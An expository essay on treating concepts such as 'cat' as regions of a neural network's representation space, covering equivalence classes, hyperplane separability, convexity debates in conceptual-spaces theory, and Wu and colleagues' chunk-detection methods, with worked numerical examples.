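# Concepts as regions of a neural network's representation space

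## What does it mean to call "cat" a region inside a network?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It does so in stages called layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number from the numbers in the previous layer. A photograph enters as a long list of pixel values. The first layer turns that list into a second list, the next layer turns the second into a third, and so on until the last layer produces, say, probabilities for "cat" and "dog". Language models do much the same with text, except that every layer produces a separate list for each word or piece of a word.

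An activation vector is the list of numbers that the units of one layer produce for one input. Researchers who borrow from neuroscience also call it population activity. If a layer has d units, each vector has d numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. This is the layer's representation space, and it contains every activation vector the layer could produce. In a large language model, d is in the thousands, so nobody can draw the space, but distance is calculated as it is in two dimensions, by taking the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two vectors' coordinates.

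The activation vectors of a layer with only two units can be plotted on paper. Suppose that a few hundred photographs of cats give vectors close to (4, 1), and that photographs of dogs give vectors close to (1, 4). On the plot, the vectors form two clouds whose centres are about 4.2 apart. If every vector is within 1 of the centre of its own cloud, a circle of radius 1 around (4, 1) encloses all the cats and none of the dogs. A new photograph that gives (4.3, 0.8) falls inside the circle, and one that gives (1.2, 3.9) falls outside it.

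On this view, a network has the concept "cat" when its representation space has a region of this kind and the network treats all inputs that land there as the same entity. A tabby on a sofa and a Siamese in the snow are very different lists of pixels, and their activation vectors differ a little too, but both count as cats because both vectors fall in the region. The view does not require a unit that responds only to cats or a definition of a cat stored in the network. Neuroscientists similarly describe the population activity that an object evokes in the brain as a geometric shape, called a manifold. The Simons Foundation's *How Do Our Brains Classify Similar Objects?* (2023) reports a theory in which the geometry of these manifolds limits how many things a network can classify. When the manifolds for cats and dogs were small, more of the animals could be told apart correctly.

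Calling a region "cat" for the network means that the later layers do the same thing, in the relevant respect, wherever in the region the vector lies. This is a stronger claim than drawing a circle around a cloud of points, which any observer can do. Suppose the next layer of the toy network outputs "cat" whenever the first number exceeds the second. Then every point in the observer's circle gets the output "cat", but so does (9, 0), which lies far outside it. The circle is correct but covers only a small part of the network's cat region.

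### Regions and linear subspaces

A region of this kind is sometimes called a "subspace", which can mislead readers who know linear algebra. There, a subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set through the origin, and adding two members, or multiplying one by any number, always gives another member. The disc of cats has neither property. For example, the points (4.5, 1) and (4, 1.5) each lie half a unit from the centre of the disc, whose radius is 1, but their sum, (8.5, 2.5), lies about 4.7 units from the centre.

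This result does not depend on which points we chose. Let a ball (the counterpart of a disc in any number of dimensions) have centre c and radius r, and let x and y be two points in it. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x + y to c is at least ‖c‖ − 2r, where ‖c‖ is the distance from the origin to c. So if the centre is more than 3r from the origin, no two members of the ball add up to a member. The toy layer meets this condition, since ‖c‖ is about 4.1 and 3r is 3. Even when a ball is centred on the origin, some sums fall outside it, since doubling a point near its edge gives a point outside. The average of two members always stays inside the ball, which is why it makes sense to look for the centre of the cat cloud by averaging cat vectors.

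The choice between the two kinds of set changes what we claim about "cat". The line through the origin and (4, 1) contains (0.04, 0.01), where the layer is barely active, and (400, 100), which perhaps no photograph ever produces. The lines for "cat" and "dog" both contain the origin, so a completely inactive layer would count as both a cat and a dog. Researchers who work with lines usually mean instead that a concept gets stronger farther out along a direction. A region in the sense used here does not represent strength, since a point is either inside it or outside it.

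### Chunks and categories in psychology

In 2025 the cognitive scientist Shuchen Wu and colleagues took up the idea of concept regions, which they called "chunks". The word has long had a rather different meaning in psychology. George Miller popularized it in 1956 when he argued that short-term memory holds only a handful of chunks, however much information each one contains. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon applied the idea to chess, proposing that a master remembers a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, while a beginner has to remember the pieces one by one.

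Wu (2025), in *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo*, a doctoral dissertation on how people learn sequences, gives the example of the digits 052917080461. Twelve separate digits are hard to hold in mind, but a person who recognises the birth dates of John F. Kennedy and Barack Obama has to remember only two things. The same mechanism applies to actions. In one of the dissertation's experiments, participants pressed keys as cues for A, B, C and D appeared on a screen. A chunk in this sense is a whole whose parts predict one another, so if the pattern ABC keeps returning, a participant who sees A can anticipate B and C and press them faster.

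In *A Unified Account of Concepts and Chunks*, Singaravadivelan and Langley (2026) distinguish concepts from chunks and observe that psychologists have studied the two in nearly separate literatures. A concept denotes a set of entities or situations and characterises them by their regularities, whereas a chunk denotes several entities in a specified configuration. Their computer model of learning, TRELLIS, therefore maintains two taxonomies. One sorts composite items by their contents, so "black cat" and "black dog" are close together because they share the part "black". The other sorts items by their surroundings, so "cat" and "dog" are close together because similar words appear around them.

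A substitution test is enough here to tell a chunk from a class. The letters c, a and t form a chunk, the word "cat", and replacing the a with c or t destroys the word. Photographs of cats form a class, in which any member can replace any other. If a photograph of a Siamese replaces one of a tabby, the picture still shows a cat. In mathematics, an equivalence class is a set of items that a given rule treats as the same, where the rule meets a few formal conditions.

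The distinction between chunks and categories holds even if people learn categories by chunking, because a category learned that way still consists of alternatives. Bennett and Gobet (2025) argue in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* that people do learn categories this way. Their model CogAct, which follows the tradition of Chase and Simon, uses chunking together with attention and short- and long-term memory to learn categories in literature, chess and music from raw data. If they are right, research on chunks and research on categories have been studying the same learning mechanism.

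### Joining and grouping in Wu's sequence models

The same distinction appears in Wu's earlier models, where it is precise enough to apply to a network. The hierarchical chunking model, which Wu published with three colleagues in 2022, learns from a sequence of symbols. It starts with a dictionary of single symbols and reads the sequence by taking the longest entry that matches what comes next. With the entries 0, 1, 21, 211, 12 and 2112, for example, it cuts 010021002112000 into 0, 1, 0, 0, 21, 0, 0, 2112, 0, 0, 0. While reading, it counts how often each entry occurs and how often one entry follows another. By default it assumes that neighbouring entries are independent, so that the probability of a pair equals the product of the two separate probabilities. If a statistical test rejects independence for a pair at the 5 percent level, the model joins the two into one longer entry and reads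 the sequence again with the larger dictionary.

This procedure only makes longer strings, so it cannot learn that "cat" and "dog" are alike. Wu, Dayan and colleagues (2024) therefore added a second operation in *Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences*, and named the result the hierarchical variable learning model. In this model, a variable v denotes a set E(v) of chunks, each with a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The model proposes a variable when several distinct chunks share both a predecessor and a successor. If the chunk A precedes both ABC and DC, and the chunk ED follows both, then ABC and DC play the same role, and the model can group them under one variable. It accepts the proposal only if the set is neither too small nor too large and its members occur often enough.

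In English, the same procedure could work on "the cat ran", "the dog ran" and "the squirrel ran". The three animal words occur between the same neighbours, so a variable can cover them, which a human reader would probably label "animal". The model can then join "the", the variable and "ran" into a new, partly abstract chunk. Joining and grouping can each use the other's results, but a joined chunk is present only if all its parts occur in order, while a variable is present if any one of its members occurs.

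Grouping improves the model in a way that joining alone does not. On random 1,000-character snippets from four collections of English text, the model with variables assigned the text a higher probability than the model with chunks alone in every collection. For child-directed speech, Wu and colleagues report a negative log-likelihood (a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, where lower is better) of 1,953 with variables and 2,784 without. The gap is smaller in the other collections; for samples from the British National Corpus, the figures are about 3,108 and 3,592.

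### From sequences to network activity

The step from symbols to networks came in February 2025 with *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability*, by Wu, Alaniz and colleagues. They observe that people cope with a flood of sensory data by dividing it into recurring patterns, which works because the data are full of regularities. They argue that a network that has learned to predict such data well should mirror those regularities in its activity, and they call this the reflection hypothesis. If it holds, an observer can divide the network's activity in the same way, and the recurring pieces should correspond to things people have names for.

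It is a hypothesis, and Wu had reasons to doubt it. In the dissertation, from May of the same year, Wu warns that a model's success at predicting and generating sentences does not guarantee that entities reliably emerge inside it. Wu, Alaniz and colleagues are more confident in the later version of the interpretability work, *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025), where they reject the description of networks as inherently opaque. They describe a chunk informally as a recurring pattern of activity that lets an observer predict the model's next step and matches something the observer can recognise. In the accompanying slides, they define a chunk more exactly as a ball around a prototypical activation vector, in a subset of the layer's dimensions.

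The meaning of "chunk" has changed here. In the summary for general readers, Wu and colleagues still explain human chunking in the psychologists' sense, as the grouping of elements that occur together. A ball of activation vectors instead groups alternatives, which the layer produces on different occasions, and any one of them counts as "cat". By the logic of the sequence models, this makes the cat region a variable. Calling the region a class of states that count as the same is an interpretation, since the definition supplies only a distance threshold and a yes-or-no test. But it is the natural interpretation, and it explains why one would speak of a concept here.

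The older sense of "chunk" still partly applies. For a vector to fall in the ball, many units have to be near their typical values at the same time, and this joint pattern resembles the letters of a word. The region is therefore like a chunk when we look across units on a single occasion, and like a category when we look across occasions. One of the group's three methods for finding chunks also joins states that often follow one another in time, which is chunking as Miller or Chase would have understood it. But to explain what it is for a network to have the concept "cat", we need to compare occasions, so "category" is the better word.

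The parallel with the sequence models is limited, because the variable learning model groups items by shared neighbours in the sequence, while a ball groups activation vectors by how close together they lie. Two words can share neighbours in a text without being close together in a given layer of a network, and words that are close in one layer may not be close in the next.

An old theory of human categories is closer to the ball. Prototype theory, as Bennett and Gobet describe it, holds that the mind stores one summary of a category's characteristic features and judges a new item by its similarity to that summary, so each judgement needs only one distance. Exemplar theory holds that the mind stores many individual instances and compares the new item with all of them. Other models fall in between, with a few clusters for each category. In terms of regions, a prototype with a cut-off gives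 a ball, while stored exemplars can mark out a region of almost any shape. Exemplar models did better in laboratory studies of artificial categories with complicated boundaries, but Bennett and Gobet cite a study with 10,000 natural images and more than 500,000 human decisions in which they had no such advantage. The ball is therefore a reasonable first guess at the shape of a concept, though evidence about people cannot establish the shape of a region in a network.

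In a language model, the items in the region are occurrences of a word in text rather than photographs. Wu and colleagues use "cheese" as their example. A "cat" region built this way groups occurrences of "cat" from many sentences. It may also include "kitten", but one has to look at the activation vectors to find out.

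## How does a classifier divide inputs into classes of the same thing?

A classifier is a function that assigns one label to every item it receives. Items with the same label form a group and count as the same thing. To apply this to a network, we split its computation at the layer of interest. The function f turns an input into that layer's activation vector, and the function g turns an activation vector into a label. A photograph x then gets the label g(f(x)).

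Two photographs x and x′ are related, written x ~ x′, when they get the same label, that is, when g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)). This is an equivalence relation. It is reflexive because every photograph has the same label as itself. It is symmetric because if x has the same label as x′, then x′ has the same label as x. It is transitive because if x has the same label as x′, and x′ has the same label as x″, then x has the same label as x″. The proof uses only the equality of labels, so it holds for any f and g.

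An equivalence relation produces a partition, a division into classes that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Every photograph is in some class because it is equivalent to itself. If two classes shared a photograph, transitivity would make every member of one equivalent to every member of the other, so they would be a single class.

The classifier also divides the activation vectors into classes that match the classes of photographs. Let R(cat) be the set of all vectors h for which g(h) is "cat", and define R(dog) in the same way. These sets are regions of representation space, and a photograph is in the class of cats exactly when its vector is in R(cat). A region usually also contains vectors that no photograph produces, so two classifiers that differ only in how they label such vectors have different regions but sort the photographs identically.

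### Whose classifier is it?

A classifier g is total if it labels every vector in the space. Any total g has well-defined regions, even if its rule is arbitrary. For example, the rule "cat if the first number, rounded down, is even, and dog otherwise" divides the plane into definite stripes. So when people disagree about whether a network has a well-defined region for "cat", they are disagreeing about which g to use, and whether that g is part of the network or was chosen by the person studying it.

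For a network that labels images, the obvious g is all the layers after the cut, followed by the choice of the most probable label. The resulting regions belong to the network because they depend only on what it computes after the cut. If we move the cut one layer later, f includes one more layer and g one fewer, but g(f(x)) is still the label that the whole network gives to x. The classes of photographs therefore stay the same, though the regions may look quite different from layer to layer.

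A language model has no such obvious g. Its output is a list of probabilities for the next piece of text. If g picks the most probable next word, a sentence about a cat and one about spilled coffee may end up in the same class because "floor" is likely to come next in both. Two occurrences of "cat" may end up in different classes because one precedes "food" and the other "sat". If g returns the whole list of probabilities instead, nearly every vector is in a class of its own. (The later layers also combine the vectors of different words, so the output depends on more than the one vector we cut out.)

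A researcher who wants a region for "cat" in a language model therefore has to supply a g herself, for instance by comparing each vector with an average of vectors recorded at the word "cat". Her regions are as well defined as an image classifier's, but she chose them, and what the later layers compute may not depend on them.

### When does a human category have a region?

Suppose people have given every photograph x a label t(x). A region for each human category exists if some function g of the activation vector f(x) satisfies g(f(x)) = t(x) for every x. Such a g exists exactly when no two photographs with different human labels have the same activation vector.

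The condition is necessary because g receives only the vector. If photographs of a cat and a dog produce the same vector, g must give them the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. The condition is also sufficient, because when it holds we can define g(h) as the human label of any photograph whose vector is h. All photographs with that vector have the same label, so it doesn't matter which one we pick. We can give any label to vectors that no photograph produces.

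A region can contain one input and exclude another only if their vectors differ, though any difference is enough, however small. This condition can fail in practice. Many language models begin by looking up one fixed vector for each word or piece of a word. At that stage, the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money have the same vector, so no region can contain one sense and exclude the other. Later layers add information from the rest of the sentence, and the two vectors become different.

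For a finite collection of cat and dog photographs with distinct vectors, separate regions are easy to construct. If δ is the smallest distance between any two of the vectors, then balls of radius δ/3 around each vector do not touch. The balls around the cat vectors form a cat region, and those around the dog vectors form a separate dog region. The same construction works for any assignment of labels, even a random one.

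A region made of scattered specks is hard to regard as a single concept, so we might require a simpler boundary. The simplest is a hyperplane, the counterpart in d dimensions of a straight line in the plane. It consists of all vectors h with w·h + b = 0, where w is a list of d weights, b is a single number, and w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries. When d is large, this requirement rules out very little. Suppose we have d + 1 vectors in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than d of them, and we give each a target of +1 or −1 in any pattern. Requiring w·h + b to equal the target for every vector gives d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, and general position guarantees a solution. The corresponding hyperplane has all the +1 vectors on one side and all the −1 vectors on the other. In a layer with 4,096 units, a hyperplane can therefore separate 4,097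 such vectors however they are labelled.

With more vectors the guarantee lapses, but only gradually. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the exact count by adding one vector at a time. He considers hyperplanes through the origin in D dimensions. Allowing an offset b is equivalent to adding a dimension, so D = d + 1 in our case. Let L(n, D) be the number of labellings of n vectors that some hyperplane can separate. When a new vector arrives, each of these labellings extends to at least one separable labelling of the larger set. It extends to two if a separating hyperplane can pass through the new vector, because a tiny shift then puts the vector on either side. There are L(n, D − 1) labellings of this kind, since forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension. Hence

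L(n + 1, D) = L(n, D) + L(n, D − 1).

For n points in general position, the number of two-class labellings that a hyperplane can separate is twice the sum of the binomial coefficients "n − 1 choose i" for i from 0 to D − 1, where D is one more than the number of dimensions. For four points in the plane, D is 3 and the count is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, out of 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the only labellings a line cannot separate are the two that give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels. In a layer with 4,096 units, hyperplanes can separate exactly half of all the labellings of 8,194 vectors in general position.

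A boundary that separates the vectors we have may be useless for classifying a new one. *Curse of dimensionality*, on the pattern-recognition site 37steps, concludes this about flat boundaries because they can be constructed for random labels too, so there is no reason to expect them to predict the labels of new objects. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calls a new vector ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both fit the old labels put it on opposite sides. By his formula, with 4,097 old vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the new vector is ambiguous for all but two of the 2⁴⁰⁹⁷ possible labellings. With 8,192 old vectors and a random separable labelling, the probability of ambiguity is still about 98 percent.

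Cover's figures are for arbitrary labels, and he explicitly leaves out the possibility that vectors bunch together by category. If a network does bunch its cat vectors together, a boundary fitted to some of them has a good chance of classifying the others correctly. Researchers need new photographs to establish whether this is true of a particular network. When they have fewer vectors than units, they learn almost nothing about the network from finding a hyperplane that separates the cats from the dogs.

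### Nearest centres and separate detectors

A simple way to build a total classifier is to choose a centre for each concept and give every vector the label of the nearest centre. In a layer with two units, for example, the centre for "cat" might be at (2, 0) and the centre for "dog" at (0, 2). The vector (10, 9) is far from both, but its squared distance is 8² + 9² = 145 to the cat centre and 10² + 7² = 149 to the dog centre, so the rule labels it "cat". The rule would give the same label to a vector a million units away if the cat centre were slightly nearer.

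The region that belongs to a centre under this rule is its Voronoi cell, and its sides are always flat. A vector h is at least as near to centre a as to centre b when ‖h − a‖² ≤ ‖h − b‖². Expanding both sides and cancelling ‖h‖² gives 2(b − a)·h ≤ ‖b‖² − ‖a‖². The vectors that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a hyperplane, including the hyperplane itself. With several centres, a cell is the overlap of several half-spaces. In the example, the inequality holds when the first number is at least as large as the second. Vectors on the boundary, such as (1, 1), are equally near to both centres, so a total classifier needs another rule to break the tie.

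Alternatively, each concept can have its own detector, a yes-or-no function independent of the others. Suppose each detector accepts the vectors in a ball around its centre. If the squared radius is 1, neither detector accepts (1.2, 0.9), whose squared distances to the centres are 1.45 and 2.65. Increasing the squared radius to 5 makes both detectors accept (1, 1), whose squared distance to each centre is 2.

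| Activation vector | Nearest centre | Balls of squared radius 1 | Balls of squared radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | cat | cat | cat |
| (1.2, 0.9) | cat | neither | both |
| (1, 1) | tie | neither | both |
| (10, 9) | cat | neither | neither |

No radius makes the two balls a partition, because they overlap as soon as the squared radius reaches 2, and at any radius some vectors lie outside both. Separate detectors of this kind leave gaps, overlaps or both. The chunks of Wu and colleagues are also balls, with one detector for each concept, so they do not give a partition either. Their unsupervised method does give one, apart from ties, because it matches each vector to the most similar entry in a list.

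Suppose two vectors count as the same thing when at least one detector accepts both. With the small balls, no detector accepts (1.2, 0.9), so it is not the same as itself, and the relation is not reflexive. With the large balls, the cat detector accepts both (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the dog detector accepts both (1, 1) and (0, 2), but no detector accepts both (2, 0) and (0, 2). So (1, 1) is the same as each of the other two, but they are not the same as each other, and the relation is not transitive.

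We can recover a partition by grouping vectors that get the same answer from every detector. Two detectors give up to four classes: cat only, dog only, both and neither. But "neither" is a class only in the formal sense. With the small balls, it contains (1.2, 0.9), which lies between the two animals, and (10, 9), which is far from them.

However, overlap between regions is not always a fault. A cat is also an animal, but a partition with both labels would force us to choose one. *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (Chella, Frixione and Lieto, 2017) describes an old puzzle about the concept "pet fish". A typical pet is furry and warm, and a typical fish is greyish, but a typical pet fish is none of these. Regions for "pet" and "fish" can both contain the goldfish, even if it is far from both centres, whereas the nearest-centre rule would assign it to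 only one of them.

We cannot divide vectors into classes just by counting two as the same whenever they are closer together than 1, because this relation is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive. On a line, 0 is within 1 of 0.8, and 0.8 is within 1 of 1.6, but 0 and 1.6 are more than 1 apart. If we make the relation transitive by putting everything connected by such steps into one class, then 0 is in the same class as 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and every further point in the series. A long enough chain of intermediate pictures could link a cat to a dog in this way. A ball avoids this problem because it compares every vector with one fixed centre. However, two members of a ball can be nearly twice the radius apart, while a member and a non-member can be arbitrarily close.

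### Conceptual spaces and the case for convexity

The arguments so far allow a concept's region to have any shape. Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University, holds that the concepts people actually use have much simpler shapes. In his theory, a conceptual space has an axis for each of several qualities, such as temperature, brightness or pitch. Each object is a point in the space, and more similar objects are closer together. Gärdenfors (2004) proposes in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* that a natural concept is a convex region, one that contains every point between any two of its members. For example, if two shades are both red, any shade between them is red too.

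Gärdenfors's best evidence comes from perception, where psychologists know something about the axes. Languages divide up the colours differently, but he takes Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's 1969 study of basic colour terms as strong support for the view that they all divide them into convex regions. Two frequencies in the voice, the first and second formants, are generally enough to identify a vowel. When Fairbanks and Grubb plotted spoken American vowels by these frequencies in 1961, the examples of each vowel occupied a convex area. Gärdenfors wanted a criterion that would exclude concepts like the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. Grue is not convex in the ordinary space of colours and times. Gärdenfors regards convexity as necessary for a natural concept but perhaps not sufficient.

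Gärdenfors also connects convexity with prototype theory. If each concept has a prototype and every object belongs to the concept with the nearest one, the concepts are Voronoi cells. Under ordinary Euclidean distance, each cell is an overlap of half-spaces, and any overlap of half-spaces is convex. A mind using this scheme would need to remember only the prototypes and could work out the boundaries from them.

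The main objection, which Hernández-Conde makes in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, is that prototypes require only star-shaped regions, not convex ones. In a star-shaped region, the straight path from any member to the prototype stays inside the region. A five-pointed star has this property but is not convex, since a line between two of its tips leaves it. His proof starts with an object O that belongs with the prototype P, which means that no other prototype is nearer to O than P is. The ball around O that reaches as far as P therefore has no other prototype inside it. For any point A between O and P, the ball around A that reaches as far as P fits inside the first ball, so P is also the nearest prototype to A.

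Whether prototypes produce convex regions therefore depends on how we measure distance. Minkowski distance raises the difference along each axis to a power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. It is Euclidean distance when p = 2, and the distance a taxi covers on a grid of streets when p = 1. Hernández-Conde cites experiments by Handel and Imai in which p = 1.7 best fit people's judgements. At that value, the boundaries between cells bend and the cells need not be convex. Gärdenfors had also appealed to Gerhard Jäger's work on the evolution of language, in which convex categories emerge. Hernández-Conde replies that this result isn't evidence for convexity because Jäger assumed Euclidean distance from the start.

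Even Euclidean distance does not guarantee convexity if some concepts have more weight than others. Someone who has seen hundreds of dogs and only a few foxes might be readier to call a doubtful animal a dog. Hernández-Conde models this by multiplying the distance to a prototype by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples behind it, so that rare concepts seem farther away. Suppose that our cat centre at (2, 0) is based on so many examples that its weight is practically 1, while our dog centre at (0, 2) is based on a single example and has a weight of 2. The region for "dog" shrinks to a disc of radius 1.9, and the region for "cat" is the rest of the plane. The vector (−3, 5) is about 7.1 from the cat centre and 4.2 from the dog centre, but doubling the second distance gives 8.5, so the vector counts as a cat. The straight line from this vector to the cat centre passes through the dog centre,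 so the cat region is neither convex nor star-shaped around its prototype. If people do weight concepts this way, then star-shapedness, the weaker condition that Hernández-Conde offers in place of convexity, fails too.

In *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, a preprint of his 2019 chapter *Convexity is an empirical law in the theory of conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors accepts most of the mathematics, including that prototypes alone imply only star-shaped regions and that other distances or weights can make the cells non-convex. But he says he proposed convexity as a prediction about human concepts, not as something that must hold, and that most of the theory's empirical content comes from it. He denies that all concepts are Voronoi cells, because "long" and "heavy" cover convex ranges without having prototypes. He also knows of no psychological data that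 support the weights.

Gärdenfors also answers two supposed counterexamples to convexity. Swans are either black or white, so their colours do not form a convex set, but he replies that colour does not determine what a swan is. A yellow bird that was like a swan in every other respect would count as a swan. An apple has a dent at the top, so its outline is not convex, but the theory is about the set of apple shapes. Any shape between two apple shapes should also be an apple shape.

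I find the reply convincing as a defence of the theory's logic, but if convexity is a prediction, it cannot also define a concept's region, because a definition cannot turn out to be false. The prediction is also testable only where someone has specified the axes independently, and Gärdenfors admits that he has not yet done this for shape, the domain of the apple example.

*Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2018) keeps the geometry but points out a problem with convexity, and uses fuzzy star-shaped sets instead, in which membership is a matter of degree. These sets can also represent correlations between different kinds of quality. *Conceptual spaces* (Scholz and Vosgerau, 2025) questions whether convexity and economy make a concept natural or only easy for a mind to use.

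Each unit in a network supplies an axis, so researchers can measure convexity directly. Whether a concept is convex may depend on the layer, though, because the step from one layer to the next can bend the space. For example, a concept that covers all numbers below −1 and all numbers above 1 is not convex, because it is in two pieces. If the next layer computes the absolute value, it maps both pieces to the numbers above 1, which form a convex set.

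Chella and colleagues suggest using conceptual spaces to interpret the hidden layers of networks. Their clearest case is the radial basis function network, in which each unit stores a centre and responds more strongly to inputs nearer that centre. Each unit then acts as a prototype, and an animal that is half lion and half goat is a point almost equally far from the lion and goat prototypes. Most language models have no such units, so researchers have to estimate a centre for "cat" from recorded activation vectors.

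## How are concept regions found in a trained network?

Any estimate of a concept's region starts from a record of the network's activity. A researcher feeds text to a trained network, chooses a layer and saves that layer's sequence of activation vectors h(1), h(2), …, h(n), one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The researcher then divides up this record without changing the network.

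Wu and colleagues use three methods to find concept regions. For layers with few units, they use discrete sequence chunking. For large layers, they use population averaging if they know where the concept occurs in the text, and unsupervised chunk discovery if they don't. The methods produce regions of different shapes, so two researchers who use different methods on the same layer can disagree about whether a vector is in the region for "cat" without either having made a mistake.

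### Discrete sequence chunking

This method suits small recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a single activation vector, which carries information from earlier symbols. Wu and colleagues trained such networks to predict the next letter in artificial sequences where the word ABCD recurred among other letters.

The method takes all the values a unit had during the record, sorts them into a few clusters, and replaces each value with the number of the cluster whose centre is nearest. Doing this separately for every unit turns a vector of d activities into a string of d cluster numbers.

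Suppose a layer has two units. The clusters of unit 1 have centres 0 and 1, and those of unit 2 have centres −1, 0 and 2. The boundaries lie halfway between neighbouring centres, at 0.5 for unit 1 and at −0.5 and 1 for unit 2. If we number each unit's clusters from 1 upwards, the vectors (0.7, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.8) both become the string 22. The vector (0.4, 0.4) becomes 12, although it is closer to (0.7, 0.4) than (0.9, 0.8) is.

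All vectors with the same string form a cell. In this example, the cells are six rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, and the outer ones extend to infinity. With more units, the cells are boxes in more dimensions. Every vector has exactly one string, apart from ties at the boundaries, so the cells partition the space. Each cell is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces.

The method then starts from the distinct strings in the record and, like the hierarchical chunking model, repeatedly joins neighbours into longer entries. In every round it joins the most frequent pairs above a threshold, as text compression programs do. Unlike the hierarchical chunking model, it does not test for independence, so it can join two very common states that follow each other by chance.

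A joined entry is a path through several cells, so no single activation vector can be a member of it. It defines a region in a larger space with d axes for each step of the path. To get a region for one letter, we need a look-up table from strings to letters. If the table lists several strings for the same letter, the letter's region is the union of their cells, which may be in separate places.

The method is impractical for large layers because it requires an exact match on every unit. With only two clusters per unit, a layer of 4,096 units has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ cells. If each unit independently had a 99 percent chance of being in the same cluster at two occurrences of "cat", the probability that the two strings matched completely would be about 10⁻¹⁸.

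### Population averaging

Population averaging lets each unit vary a little and ignores the units that vary too much. However, the researcher has to choose a pattern s, such as the word "cheese", and know the set V(s) of all positions where it occurs. For a word of several tokens, Wu and colleagues use the position of the last token.

The method first averages the vectors recorded at the positions in V(s):

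m = (1/|V(s)|) Σ h(j), summed over all j in V(s).

It then selects units. The researcher sets a tolerance, tol, and the method keeps unit i only if the unit's activity was within tol of its mean at every occurrence. The units that pass make up the support set:

C(s) = { i : |h_i(j) − m_i| ≤ tol for every j in V(s) }.

Any vector h now has a score, which is its squared distance from the mean on the units of the support set, divided by the number of units in the whole layer:

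score(h) = (1/d) Σ (h_i − m_i)², summed over all i in C(s).

The threshold Δ(s) is the largest score among the recorded occurrences:

Δ(s) = max score(h(j)), taken over all j in V(s).

The detector outputs 1 if score(h) ≤ Δ(s), and 0 otherwise. Formally, a chunk for s consists of a support set C(s), the mean activity of the units in that set, and a threshold Δ(s). Its region contains every vector for which the detector outputs 1. Wu and colleagues describe this region as a closed ball with radius Δ, but the score is a squared distance divided by d, so the radius in ordinary distance is √(dΔ). Dividing by d doesn't change which vectors the detector accepts, because it reduces the scores and the threshold by the same factor.

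Here is a case small enough to do by hand. A layer has four units, and the text contains "cat" three times, with the vectors

(1.0, 0.2, 3.0, −1.0), (1.2, 0.2, −1.0, −1.1) and (0.8, 0.2, 1.0, −0.9).

Their mean is (1.0, 0.2, 1.0, −1.0). The largest deviations from it are 0.2 on unit 1, 0 on unit 2, 2 on unit 3 and 0.1 on unit 4. With a tolerance of 0.5, the support set is units 1, 2 and 4. The first vector equals the mean on these units, so its score is 0. The other two each score (0.2² + 0² + 0.1²)/4 = 0.0125, so Δ = 0.0125. The radius in ordinary distance is √0.05, or about 0.22.

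The vector (1.1, 0.2, 50, −1.0) scores 0.1²/4 = 0.0025. The detector accepts it, even though 50 is far from any recorded value for unit 3, because unit 3 is outside the support set. If a new sentence about a cat gives (1.3, 0.2, −5, −1.0), the score is 0.3²/4 = 0.0225, and the detector wrongly rejects it because unit 1 is 0.1 above its highest recorded value.

V(s) can contain positions near the word instead of those of the word itself. Wu and colleagues also average the vectors one or two tokens after a word, to study how the network retains it, and one or two tokens before, to study how the network predicts it. For "cheese", they found smaller sets of units at these positions than at the word itself. The selection rule would tend to produce this difference anyway, because the tokens around "cheese" differ from sentence to sentence, so their vectors vary more.

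### What the threshold and the support set imply

In the full representation space, the region is a ball only if every unit is in the support set. Otherwise it is a cylinder, in which the values of the supporting units lie within a ball and the other units can take any value. For example, a disc in the plane becomes an infinitely long column if we add a third axis and allow any value along it. The cat region in the example is unbounded along unit 3 in the same way. The region is still convex, because a point between two members is never farther from the mean, measured on the supporting units, than the farther of the two.

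The tolerance is the only number in this procedure that the researcher has to set. Wu and colleagues try 40 values, 2 × 0.8^i for i from 0 to 39, from 2 down to about 0.0003. They look for the one that gives a high true positive rate (the share of real occurrences that the detector reports) and a low false positive rate (the share of other positions that it wrongly reports) on the training data.

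On the data that set the threshold, however, the true positive rate is 1 at every tolerance. Δ is the largest score among the recorded occurrences, so none of them can exceed it, whichever units are in the support set. The search can therefore improve only the false positive rate. To see how, we can add two dogs to the example, (3.0, 0.2, 1.0, −1.0) and (1.0, 0.2, 2.0, 0.0), and go through all 40 tolerances.

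| Tolerance | Support set | Δ | Cats accepted | Dogs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.0125 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| 1.6 to 0.21 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.0125 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.17 to 0.11 | 2, 4 | 0.0025 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.088 to 0.0003 | 2 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

A stricter tolerance removes units, which has two opposite effects on the region. Δ falls, since the variable units contribute most to the scores, so the region narrows along the remaining axes. But the region also becomes unbounded along each removed unit's axis. At a tolerance of 2, unit 3 makes the ball so wide that it includes both dogs. At 0.17, the method has dropped unit 1, the only unit that distinguished the first dog from the cats. The best tolerance is somewhere in between, so it is worth trying many.

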